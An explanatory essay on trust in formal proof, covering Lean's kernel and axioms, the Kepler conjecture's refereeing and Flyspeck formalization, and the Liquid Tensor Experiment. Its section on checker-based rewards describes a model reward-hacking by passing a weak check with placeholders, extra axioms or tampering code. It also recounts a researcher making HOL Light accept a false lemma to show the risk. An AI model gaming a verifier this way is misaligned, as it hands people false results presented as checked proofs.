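# Lessons on trust from large mathematical formalization projects

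## What a proof checker certifies

Formalization means rewriting mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every inference. Mathematicians do this in a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs. The best known include Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq. Over three decades, mathematicians have formalized some famous and difficult results, including the four-colour theorem on the colouring of maps, the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal balls and, in 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales (2026), who directed the Kepler project, describes a formal proof in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person could do this by hand in theory, but there are so many steps that in practice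 a computer does it.

AI developers have recently also begun using proof checkers to train models, rewarding a model whenever the checker accepts a formal proof it has written. Whether acceptance is a good reward depends on what it establishes. This is easier to see by comparing it with the older way of judging a proof, which is to ask another mathematician to read it.

### How a referee judges a proof

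An editor sends a paper to a referee, an expert in the same field who reports on whether the proof is right. The referee reads an informal proof, which is written for human readers and leaves out steps that experts can fill in. These steps are left out deliberately, because a proof that included every step would be too long for anyone to follow.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and 100 technical reports by referees. Editors usually ask for only one report on correctness, because reading a proof properly is too much work to duplicate. The interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours, though some recalled spending fifty hours on a paper, or six weeks on nothing else. Many said that they look for the skeleton of the argument and spend their time on the step where the real difficulty has to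 lie, rather than reading line by line. One would open a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". They pass over stretches that look plausible, and slow down where a result seems too strong for its method or where the writing suddenly gets vaguer. An author with a long record of sound papers also tends to get a lighter reading than a recent PhD.

Referees seldom find a fatal mistake in a paper. Much more often they find a gap, a place where they cannot see how one line leads to the next. Gaps are hard to judge because the author may have skipped a routine step, the argument may have a real hole, or the referee may have missed something. One interviewee spent several weeks working through a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe it but could not find an error.

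Everyone Greiffenhagen spoke to put the main responsibility for correctness on the author, and they made only a modest claim for refereeing, that it "adds a bit of certainty". Their accounts focused more on higher-ranked journals, where quite a few of them thought referees take more care, so refereeing in general is probably less careful than they described.

### How a proof assistant judges a proof

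A proof assistant checks every step of a proof in the same way, including steps that any expert would accept without checking. The details differ between systems. This section uses Lean as its example because it is the most popular among mathematicians and much of the recent AI work uses it.

The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Most of the definitions already exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where people review every addition. According to Hales, Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can cite any of it, so nobody has to prove the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again.

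Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe how Lean processes a proof. The statement to be proved is the first goal. The user gives a series of tactics, commands such as "split this into cases" or "apply that lemma", and each tactic replaces a goal with simpler ones until none remain. Lean uses the tactics to build a proof term, a single, sometimes enormous expression that records how the conclusion follows. The term then goes to the kernel, the small part of the program that does the final check of whether the proof is valid.

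The kernel checks proofs using type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying that function to a proof of A therefore gives a proof of B. If a term applies it to a proof of something else, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the term. Lean handles all of mathematics with a fixed list of rules of this kind. In an example from the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, a single tactic produces a very short proof term for 2 + 2 = 4, and the kernel does the arithmetic itself while checking the term.

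This division of labour is the main reason for trusting the result. Tactics are complicated programs, and people keep adding new ones. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but the kernel still checks any term it produces. The kernel checks proofs written by AI systems in the same way.

Rules alone do not get mathematics started; it also needs axioms, statements that a proof may use without proving them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

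- `propext` treats two statements as equal when each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes objects equal once a construction has grouped them as equivalent, as clock arithmetic does with 1 and 13.

Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, and a false axiom undermines every proof that relies on it, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets it accept a file with a missing proof, so users can draft a long argument before filling in the hard parts. The placeholder is itself an axiom, and according to Lean's documentation it "can be used to prove anything".

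### Reading a formal statement

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Anthropic's AI model Claude produced the first complete formal proof of this in August 2026. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the statement Claude proved, which is short enough to read in full.

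| Lean | Reading |
|---|---|
| `theorem fermat_last_theorem` | Here is a theorem with this name. A proof must follow. |
| `(n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n)` | Let n be a natural number, and assume that n is at least 3. The label `hn` lets the proof refer to the assumption. |
| `(a b c : ℕ)` | Let a, b and c be natural numbers. |
| `(ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)` | Assume that all three are greater than 0. |
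| `: a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` | Then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. |

Without the condition on n, the claim would be false, since 3² + 4² = 5². The conditions on a, b and c are easier to forget, because many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, whereas Lean starts them at 0. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) has a version without them, which looks right at a glance but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

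Fermat's Last Theorem can be correctly formalized in more than one way. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* rules out nontrivial solutions in the natural numbers, while Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* uses a separate type that contains only the positive integers. The Imperial file includes a formal proof that Mathlib's version implies its own. A machine can therefore check that one formal version follows from another, but it can't check any of them against what Fermat meant, because that exists only in human language.

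A reader of these five lines also doesn't need to understand any of the proof, which runs to 13 million lines and uses modular forms and elliptic curves. This is much less work than refereeing, but it is enough only if every step from the kernel's acceptance of the proof to the truth of the theorem is sound.

### From "accepted" to "true"

Four links connect the two:

1. The formal statement, together with all the definitions it uses, means what the informal theorem means.
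2. The proof uses no placeholder and no axiom beyond the standard ones.
3. The kernel is sound, so it accepts no proof of a false statement.
4. The software ran as written, on the files that people think it checked.

A person has to check that a formal statement means what was intended. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, "not whether it is the intended statement". A statement's name is no guide, because anyone can define a complicated formula and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the statements of a number of famous theorems and conjectures. For anything else, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises that a Lean expert must confirm the statement.

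The work of checking that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem varies enormously. Even a short statement can take some thought. The version of the Kepler conjecture that the Flyspeck team proved in 2014 bounds how many ball centres fit inside a large sphere, with an error term that matters less and less as the sphere grows. It does not mention density, so the reader has to see that the bound amounts to the usual claim about density. The classification of finite simple groups, the catalogue of the building blocks of all finite groups, takes far more work to check. According to Xena, the definitions behind a recent formal statement of it run to around 5,600 lines. A mistake in the statement or its definitions can produce a misformalization, and the kernel will accept a proof of it as readily as any other.

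Lean can detect placeholders and extra axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, but people have to remember to run it. In the editor, a double blue tick beside a theorem shows that the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick still appears when an earlier lemma rests on the placeholder `sorry`, but the axiom list shows that dependence.

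A kernel is sound only if its logical rules do not allow a contradiction and its program follows those rules. On the rules, Hales points to work by Benjamin Werner in 1997, which translated ordinary set theory into a type theory of Lean's kind, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some stronger axioms. Anyone who trusts one therefore has grounds to trust the other. A defect in the program that lets a false statement through is called a soundness bug. The usual precaution is an independent checker, a separately written program that rechecks the finished proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a bug in one checker will hopefully be absent from the others. Lean now also comes with kernels that have formal consistency proofs. Those proofs rule out programming mistakes in the kernel, but de Moura, who created Lean, points out in *Lean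 Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that they assume set theory is consistent, and that a bug could still exist in the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program.

The software may also not have done what its users think it did. The Lean community lists common failures, such as a project that does not compile or a main theorem in a file that is left out of compilation. More seriously, a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and that code could tamper with the check. A tool named comparator guards against this. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file with the statement and no proof, and the other party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sealed-off environment, called a sandbox, and exports the proof. It confirms that the two statements match, including the definitions they use, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.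 It also has one or more kernels check the proof outside the sandbox.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to count. Even after a comparator check with several kernels, it includes Lean's logic, at least one of the kernels, comparator itself, the sandbox and the person who read the challenge file. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, adds the operating system and the hardware.

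The Fermat proof shows how little of a formalization people may have to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no Lean "beyond the one-line statement of the goal theorem". The finished proof has no placeholders and uses the three standard axioms, and both comparator and an independent checker named nanoda accepted it. Anthropic also used comparator to confirm that the theorem matches Mathlib's own statement. Claude wrote the roughly 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Asher found that some of them differ from their counterparts in the published papers, often because they cover only the case the argument needs. These differences don't undermine the final theorem, because a lemma that states something unexpected may be useless to the proof but cannot make the theorem false as long as the kernel has checked how everything fits together.

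Most people who hear that Lean has checked a proof will run none of these tests. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This seems to describe most readers' position. Lean is an unusually good authority, though, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

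### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. A proof reward uses the checker to do the scoring. For a statement x and an attempted proof Y,

r(x, Y) = 1 if the checker accepts Y as a proof of x, and 0 otherwise.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a model using a proof checker's verdicts. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and each candidate scored 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 if it didn't. Their method compares each score with the average for the same problem. If 8 of the 32 pass, the average is 0.25, so an accepted proof is 0.75 above it and a rejected one 0.25 below, and training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. If all 32 fail, their scores are identical and the comparison can't favor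 any of them, so Ren and colleagues used problems that were hard but within the model's reach.

No person reads the proofs in such a loop. The formula takes x as given, so any mismatch between x and its intended meaning is already there before training starts. The other links depend on the checks that developers build into the loop. A model can engage in reward hacking by getting past a weak check, which earns the same reward of 1 as a real proof. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes but aim at a valid proof, from malicious ones, which are intended to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

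The large human projects are relevant to this reward because their results depended on the same four links, so their history shows where those links have been reliable and where they have failed. But the people who worked on them wanted a real proof, while the formula above requires only that the checker accept it.

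## How the Kepler conjecture was refereed and then formalized

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which mathematicians call the face-centred cubic packing. This packing fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%, and some others match it. Johannes Kepler asserted the conjecture in a 1611 booklet on the shape of snowflakes, and hardly anyone doubted it. C. A. Rogers, who showed in 1958 that no packing can fill more than about 78%, wrote that "many mathematicians believe, and all physicists know" that the limit is 74%, as Scientific American reports.

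Proving the conjecture was much harder. In 1993 a journal published a hundred-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley, but most mathematicians do not accept it, according to *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006). Thomas Hales, one of Hsiang's critics, published explicit counterexamples to his work. In August 1998 Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) recalls hoping for quick publication, given the conjecture's history, but publication took nearly eight years.

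### The 1998 proof

A packing has infinitely many balls, so the proof first has to reduce the problem to a finite one. Hales and Ferguson cut space into cells fitted to the packing, which turned the question about density into one about a single ball and its neighbours. They recorded the arrangement of the neighbours as a planar graph, a set of dots joined by lines that don't cross, with one dot for each neighbouring ball. If some packing were denser than Kepler's, it would give a graph meeting a long list of conditions. Hales called such graphs tame, and a computer program listed all of them, a little over 5,000.

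The next step was to show that no arrangement of balls could match any of these graphs. The distances and angles must satisfy many constraints, most of them nonlinear, and Hales and Ferguson loosened these into linear ones, which computers handle well. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example. It starts with the constraints x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2, then replaces x² with a new variable y, keeping only the fact that y ≥ 4. The loosened constraints, x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, have no solution, so the original ones have none either. Such linear problems are called linear programs, and the proof needed about 100,000 of them.

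The proof also relied on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most of them in six variables, because a tetrahedron has six edges. Testing an inequality at sample points can miss a point in between where it fails. Interval arithmetic avoids this by taking a range of inputs and returning a range that is certain to contain every output. That range can be too wide to be useful. For x between 1 and 2, the plain method puts x − arctan x between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not rule out a negative value. A better method that uses derivatives gives 0.108 to 0.927, which proves that it is always positive. Where the better method also fails, the program cuts the range of inputs in half and repeats the test. Hales and Ferguson each wrote their own version of this software and compared the results.

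### Twelve referees

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, invited Hales to submit the proof, which came to 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. Most journals use one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed a dozen, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth in Budapest. Fejes Tóth's father, László, had worked out the first detailed strategy for proving the conjecture. The referees ran a seminar on the proof for three years.

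According to Szpiro, the referees checked the parts for consistency, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic of the code. They could not inspect all of the code with its inputs and outputs. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2010), by Hales, Harrison and colleagues, explains why. Hales alone had written more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's separate version ran to 137,000, though with a lot of copying. A later proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000. The programs had run thousands of times over four years, and a reader who looked for one particular calculation on the project's website would not find it. The code also used many unexplained optimizations to save time on 1990s computers, and it changed the processor's rounding settings in at least 400 places. The referees gave only "a passing glance"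 to the program that listed the tame graphs, which was over 2,000 lines of Java.

The manuscript made refereeing harder because its five papers read like lab reports and the notation changed from one to the next. MacPherson asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it.

In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was sound. They had found no errors or omissions, but they had not checked every line of code. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify the proof in future either, because they had "run out of energy". *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) quotes MacPherson as saying "We failed" about the journal's hope of building confidence in computer proofs by verifying this one completely.

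The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias later gave a more favourable account of the review, which Hales and colleagues quote in their 2017 paper. The referees had checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". They became strongly convinced that the approach was right and that it reduced the conjecture to calculations of a manageable size. Their conclusion covers the strategy and the reduction, but not whether the computers had done the calculations correctly.

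The *Annals* printed a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* printed the full one in 2006. According to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, the *Annals* editors had planned to attach a warning to the paper but left it out. They instead adopted a general policy for accepting computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems, which the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page sets out. Referees check the human part of such a proof in the traditional way. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line", but the journal looks at how the authors have guarded against errors such as rounding.

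### What "99% certain" can mean

The 99% expresses how strongly a group of experts believed, after years of work, that the proof was sound; nobody calculated it. They were presumably even more confident in the theorem, since most mathematicians already believed it, but a proof is supposed to turn that belief into certainty.

In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams, a member of the formalization team, calls the verdict most unusual because referees normally approve only proofs they are 100% certain about. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that referees are usually less certain than that. The editors he interviewed claimed only that refereeing adds a bit of certainty, and a referee who spends ten hours on a paper can hardly be surer of it than this panel was. The panel may have been unusual only in putting a number on its doubt.

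The doubt was reasonable, because a proof that rules out every case can fail because of a single bad one, and spot checks can easily miss it. If errors in the thousand inequalities were independent, each inequality would have to be right with a probability of 99.999% for all of them to be right with a probability of 99%. Spot checks can't establish anything close to that. In reality, any errors would have been far from independent, because the same software checked all the inequalities. The referees' confidence in the calculations therefore had to come mostly from confidence in the software, which was the part they had been least able to read.

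Robert Connelly of Cornell had anticipated this in American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*, where he suggested that checking the proof might be more like replicating an experiment than reading it line by line. For an experiment, 99% certainty is respectable.

The referees' 99% figure also depends on what "sound" means. They were right if it means that experts could repair any mistakes without changing the main argument, but 99% was far too high for a text of this length if it means free of mistakes.

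### Errors in the published proof

The 2010 revision lists about 45 corrections to the published text. Most fix misprints that an attentive reader could correct, but some are more serious.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misprint | The text gives a constant as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274. |
| Lost text | The definition of a constant dropped out of the published version by accident. |
| Conflicting definitions | Two definitions of one term disagree about whether it allows a certain configuration. |
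| Theorem used beyond its wording | The text states a central estimate for large regions and then applies it to smaller ones. |
| Missing case | A condition overlooks pieces that are cut off from the side. |
| Unproved step | A bound does not follow from the theorem cited for it. The repair needs a new argument and several more computer calculations. |

The largest gap took thirteen pages to close. It concerns the same central estimate, which the proof uses to rule out counterexamples. If you look out from the centre of one ball, you can mark the centres of its neighbours on the sky and draw lines between those that are close together. The lines divide the sky into regions. The estimate is much easier to prove if every region is a simple polygon, whose boundary is a single loop that never touches itself. Some regions aren't simple polygons. For instance, a region might surround a triangle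 of balls with no line to any of the others, and then its boundary is in two pieces.

Hales and Ferguson dealt with islands by rotating each one rigidly around the central ball until it was near enough to another ball for a new line to join them. This rotation does not change the quantities in the estimate. However, their proof did not cover the case where the island gets stuck on the way. The balls have radius 1 and cannot overlap, so their centres must be at least 2 apart. A ball on the island could therefore hit one hidden behind a line before any new line had formed.

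Hales and colleagues proved in the revision that this never happens. If two centres, v and w, were exactly 2 apart on opposite sides of a line, that line would have to be longer than 2.91 to leave room for them. Lines that long occur only in a few special configurations, which the proof divides into cases by how many lines lie between v and w and where those lines meet. For example, if two lines with no common endpoint lie between them, those lines would have to pass within 1.044 of each other, which the minimum distances between the balls rule out. In other cases, v and w are already connected, so the supposed island is not separate. The published proof's claim was therefore correct, but its justification was incomplete.

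People found this gap without a proof assistant, while preparing what they called a blueprint, a far more detailed version of the proof for others to formalize from. So at least some of the benefit of formalization came before the computer had checked anything, because the authors had to write out steps that a referee would have let them skip.

### A different proof

Hales had started the Flyspeck project in January 2003, "in an effort to bypass the referees", as he puts it in the retrospective. The team finished in August 2014, after about twenty work-years.

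Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it, and he counts himself a revisionist. He had little choice but to revise, because the text grew to nearly 600 pages as he spelled out the old argument, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a new way to cut up space that made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations, and Hales rebuilt the proof using it.

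The rebuilt proof turns on an inequality that is easy to state. Put the centre of one ball at the origin, and take any neighbours whose centres lie at a distance t between 2 and 2.52. Give each of them the weight

f(t) = (2.52 − t) / (2.52 − 2).

A neighbour that touches the central ball has weight 1, and one at distance 2.52 has weight 0. The inequality is that the weights never add up to more than 12. In a pile of oranges, each orange touches twelve others, so the weights add up to exactly 12. Further results connect this inequality to the density of the whole packing.

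Hales and colleagues formalized the new proof, so they do not claim in the 2017 paper to have verified the old one or its code. They report correcting hundreds of small errors along the way, and say the gap in the central estimate was the most significant.

### Four parts and one theorem

The formal proof has four parts, which the team checked in two proof assistants.

| Part | Checked in | Computing time |
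|---|---|---|
| The mathematical text | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| The list of tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| More than 23,000 inequalities | HOL Light, in about 600 separate sessions | about 5,000 processor-hours |

To formalize the text of the proof, Hales broke the argument into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. He reran the files that contributors sent in before adding them to the project. Adams says that any submission was acceptable as long as it added no new axioms and proved the lemma as Hales had stated it. The bounty therefore worked much like the reward a model gets for a proof. Checking the text part takes about 1.3 billion basic inference steps.

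The linear programs show how a formal proof can use untrusted software. An ordinary solver outside HOL Light looks for multipliers, and HOL Light then multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds them up. In one example from the 2017 paper, the weighted sum of x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and some looser limits on x and y is 0 ≤ −0.2974, which is impossible. If the solver had made a mistake, the sum would not have been a contradiction and HOL Light would have proved nothing.

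Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized the search for tame graphs in Isabelle. They rewrote the old Java program as a set of logical definitions and proved that its search misses no tame graph. In the final version, the search passes through about two billion graphs and produces a list of 18,762, which is longer than the 1998 list because the new proof defines "tame" differently. To carry out the search, Isabelle translated the definitions into an ordinary program, ran it, and accepted the result as a theorem, because taking every step through the kernel would have been far too slow.

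The inequalities took most of the computing time. HOL Light proves every sum and product as a theorem instead of relying on the processor's decimal arithmetic. The team split nearly a thousand inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones and checked them in parallel on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014. A second run at Radboud University that October took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

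These parts come together in one theorem, which HOL Light proved in a single session:

`import_tame_classification` and `the_nonlinear_inequalities` together imply `the_kepler_conjecture`.

The last of these names stands for the following statement. For every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number N of ball centres inside a sphere of radius r satisfies

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

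Dividing by r³ gives N/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so N/r³ is the share of the container that the balls fill, if we ignore that some balls stick out at the edge. As r grows, c/r approaches zero and the bound approaches π/√18, which is Kepler's figure of about 74%.

The theorem covers the text and the linear programs and assumes the other two parts. The team proved each assumption elsewhere, so no single session of any proof assistant has proved the Kepler conjecture outright. People have to satisfy themselves that the statements proved elsewhere are the ones the theorem assumes.

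### The joins between the parts

HOL Light normally has to prove a theorem from another session again before using it. To combine the 23,000 pieces of the proof of the inequalities, the team built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if its statement, and every definition, type and axiom behind it, exactly match those in the current session. It checks this by comparing short digital fingerprints. The modified version reassembled the pieces and confirmed that none was missing. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the modification, but others can read and test it.

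The tame graphs are a weaker point. Isabelle and HOL Light cannot easily exchange proofs, so the team translated the Isabelle theorem and all the definitions it uses into HOL Light by hand. In the 2017 paper, Hales and colleagues call this probably their "single greatest vulnerability to error", and in the retrospective Hales calls it the weakest link. The paper offers some reassurance. The translation was rote work that needed no mathematical reasoning, and both systems generated their lists of graphs from the same file. The theorem also concerns only graphs with at most fifteen dots, so in principle someone could expand it into one huge formula of yes-or-no variables, whose truth could not differ between the two systems. This last argument shows that a faithful translation of a true theorem is also true, but not that the team's translation is faithful.

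The retrospective describes later work on this. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the Isabelle definitions into another language, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand. Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could then check the whole list of graphs itself in about 3,000 hours. As of 2022, nobody had run this check or compared Harrison's translation with the one the project had used.

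Other people have rerun the formal proof. According to Hales, at least three parties have checked every part: the team itself, Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee. (The paper about the formal proof was also refereed, and the journal took two years to accept it.) Rerunning the proof is a good way to catch a computer fault or a missing file, but it is little help in catching a mistake in the hand translation, because that mistake would be in the files everyone reran.

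Adams wanted a more thorough check, which he called proof auditing. An independent expert would examine a finished formalization without assuming that its authors were competent or honest. The auditor would test all four links between "accepted" and "true", and check whether the software displays any formula misleadingly and whether parts proved separately fit together. Because reading half a million lines of proof files would take far too long, Adams proposed recording the basic inference steps and replaying them in a second, more trustworthy system. The auditor would then only need to examine the second system's end result.

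Adams audited the text part of Flyspeck by replaying it in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had designed for the purpose. The replay took about six hours and produced exactly the same theorem, with no added axioms. Adams then read the formal statement of the conjecture and the definition of a packing, and found both correct. He did not check the remaining definitions, the graphs or the inequalities. A full audit would have to bring the graph classification and all 600 sessions into one system, which he thought might take a month of computing. He also noted that his audit was not independent, because he had worked on Flyspeck himself.

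Adams assumed bad intent partly because the bounties gave any contributor who knew a way around the checker a reason to use it. To show that the risk was real, he took a lemma from the project's trigonometry files, changed it so that it was false, and got HOL Light to accept it with a small insertion that exploited a weakness in the underlying programming language. He printed the altered proof early in his paper and challenged readers to find the problem. His method catches it, because the file fails to run in the version of HOL Light that records the steps. Rerunning the original files would not have caught it, since HOL Light would have accepted the false lemma every time. Nothing suggests that a real contributor did this, and the successful replay is good evidence that the text part doesn't depend on such a trick.

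### A true theorem and its referees

Flyspeck settled the referees' remaining doubt. Someone could still worry about the hand translation, but that involves only one statement and its definitions, whereas the referees had been unsure about gigabytes of code and data. The theorem had been right. Bauer and Nipkow's first formalization, which used the original definition of "tame", showed that the 1998 list of tame graphs was complete, although nearly half of its 5,128 entries were duplicates or not tame.

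The formalization uncovered a bug in the Java program that the referees had only glanced at. Luckily, the original proof never ran the faulty lines, so its list of graphs was correct. But when Hales was drafting the new proof, the bug made the program miss two graphs. If that had happened in 1998, the published proof would have left two possible counterexamples unexamined, and the referees probably would not have noticed.

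The theorem's truth is weak evidence that the refereeing was good. Hsiang's paper reached the same true conclusion in 1993 and a journal accepted it, although most mathematicians reject its argument. The *Annals* panel worked far harder and judged its own limits well. It trusted the proof's strategy, which held up, and would not vouch for the code, which did contain a bug. But both the proof and its review were highly unusual, so this case is very little evidence of how often ordinary referees accept a wrong proof.

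## The Liquid Tensor Experiment and an author's doubt about his own proof

In December 2020 the number theorist Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medalist, asked for a computer check of a proof in his lecture notes. He doubted the proof himself and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. The doubts about the Kepler proof, by contrast, had come from its referees. Scholze issued his challenge in *Liquid tensor experiment* (Scholze, 2020), and a group of Lean users completed it a year and a half later. The name comes from the liquid vector spaces in the theorem and from Liquid Tension Experiment, a progressive rock band.

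### The main theorem of liquid vector spaces

Mathematicians have used topological spaces to describe closeness and continuity since 1914. Scholze and his collaborator Dustin Clausen want to replace these spaces because they fit badly with algebra. Suppose one copy of the real numbers has the usual notion of closeness, and in a second copy every number stands apart from all the others. The map that sends each number in the second copy to itself in the first is continuous and pairs every number in one copy with exactly one in the other. In ordinary algebra, such a map would show that the two copies have the same structure. Here it doesn't, because the copies have different notions of closeness, so many standard algebraic arguments fail.

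Scholze and Clausen instead use condensed sets, which describe a space by the ways of mapping profinite sets, a kind of dust, into it. Scholze's favourite example, which he also gives in Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* (2026), is the decimal expansion. Infinite strings of digits form a dust because each new digit splits them into separate groups. Gluing together the strings that stand for the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, produces the continuous line from 0 to 1.

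This approach worked very well for the p-adic numbers, an alternative to the real numbers that number theorists use, but the real numbers themselves were much harder. The main theorem of liquid vector spaces is what makes it work for them. For any numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, any profinite set S and any p-Banach space V,

Extⁱ(M(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here M(S) is the space of p′-measures, which spread positive and negative weight over S. V is a vector space where multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its length by |a|ᵖ instead of the usual |a|. If p is ½, multiplying a vector by 4 only doubles its length.

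Ext classifies the ways to build a larger group out of two given ones. For instance, two copies of the two-element group can make a four-element group in two ways, either as pairs of elements or as a group that works like a clock with four hours. Ext¹ has one element for each way, and zero stands for the pairs. If Ext¹(M(S), V) is zero, then forming pairs is the only way to combine M(S) with V. If Extⁱ(M(S), V) is also zero for higher values of i, more complicated combinations are excluded too.

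With this theorem, mathematicians can treat a large part of real analysis as algebra. They can also cite the result without looking at how the proof works.

### Why Scholze was unsure

Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reports that Scholze found the proof in one week in July 2019, writing almost nothing down. On Thursday, with one piece still missing, he went to a bar with friends. On Friday he was "completely hungover" but finished anyway, because he didn't think he could rebuild the whole argument in his head the following week. He wrote the proof down that November. In the challenge he says he spent much of 2019 obsessed with it.

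Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the formalization. In a talk on the epistemology of proof, *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023), he identifies the step Scholze was unsure of as Theorem 9.4 of the lecture notes. The theorem concerns a long chain of maps, A → B → C and so on. In ordinary algebra, such a chain is exact at B if every element of B that the next map sends to zero comes from an element of A. Theorem 9.4 is a version of this that also tracks sizes. Such an element of B still comes from an element of A, but only after the size bounds change by some factor k, and the same k must work for every S and every V.

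Sizes are awkward to track because two things of size 1 can add up to something of size 2, so the bounds keep getting worse over a long algebraic argument. Scholze's proof compensates with a series of constants, each chosen based on the earlier ones. The statement he proved by induction has the form "for all … there is … for all … there is … for all … there is …", and changing the order can make such a statement false. For example, for every number there is a larger one, but there is no number larger than all the others. Scholze thought the statement he proved might be "the most logically involved statement I have ever proved".

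Peter Scholze had several reasons to think that ordinary readers would not catch a mistake in his proof of the liquid theorem. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew all of them had stopped before reaching this proof. People who later used the theorem as a black box would have no reason to read the proof. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake was found. He considered the theorem so important to the foundations of the subject that "being 99.9% sure is not enough".

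Scholze's reputation made this worse. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that authors with a strong record get a lighter reading. Commelin expected something similar, and told Quanta Magazine he was afraid of spending two years on the check only to hear, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it". So he asked Scholze to say publicly that the check mattered, and Scholze issued the challenge in response.

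### Two milestones

Commelin made Theorem 9.4 the first target. He announced the public project on 20 January 2021, after he and two colleagues had formalized the theorem's statement. According to the Lean community's *lean liquid* repository, the work then split into two parts, proving Theorem 9.4 and proving that the main theorem follows from it.

The formalizers worked from a blueprint, as in the Kepler project. Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded the lecture notes into *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023). Mathematicians who had never used Lean could follow it, and each item linked to the matching Lean code. A graph showed which results depended on which others and what remained to be done. Commelin posted pieces of the proof on a discussion board, and people picked the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student who worked on related problems,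 spent a week on one lemma.

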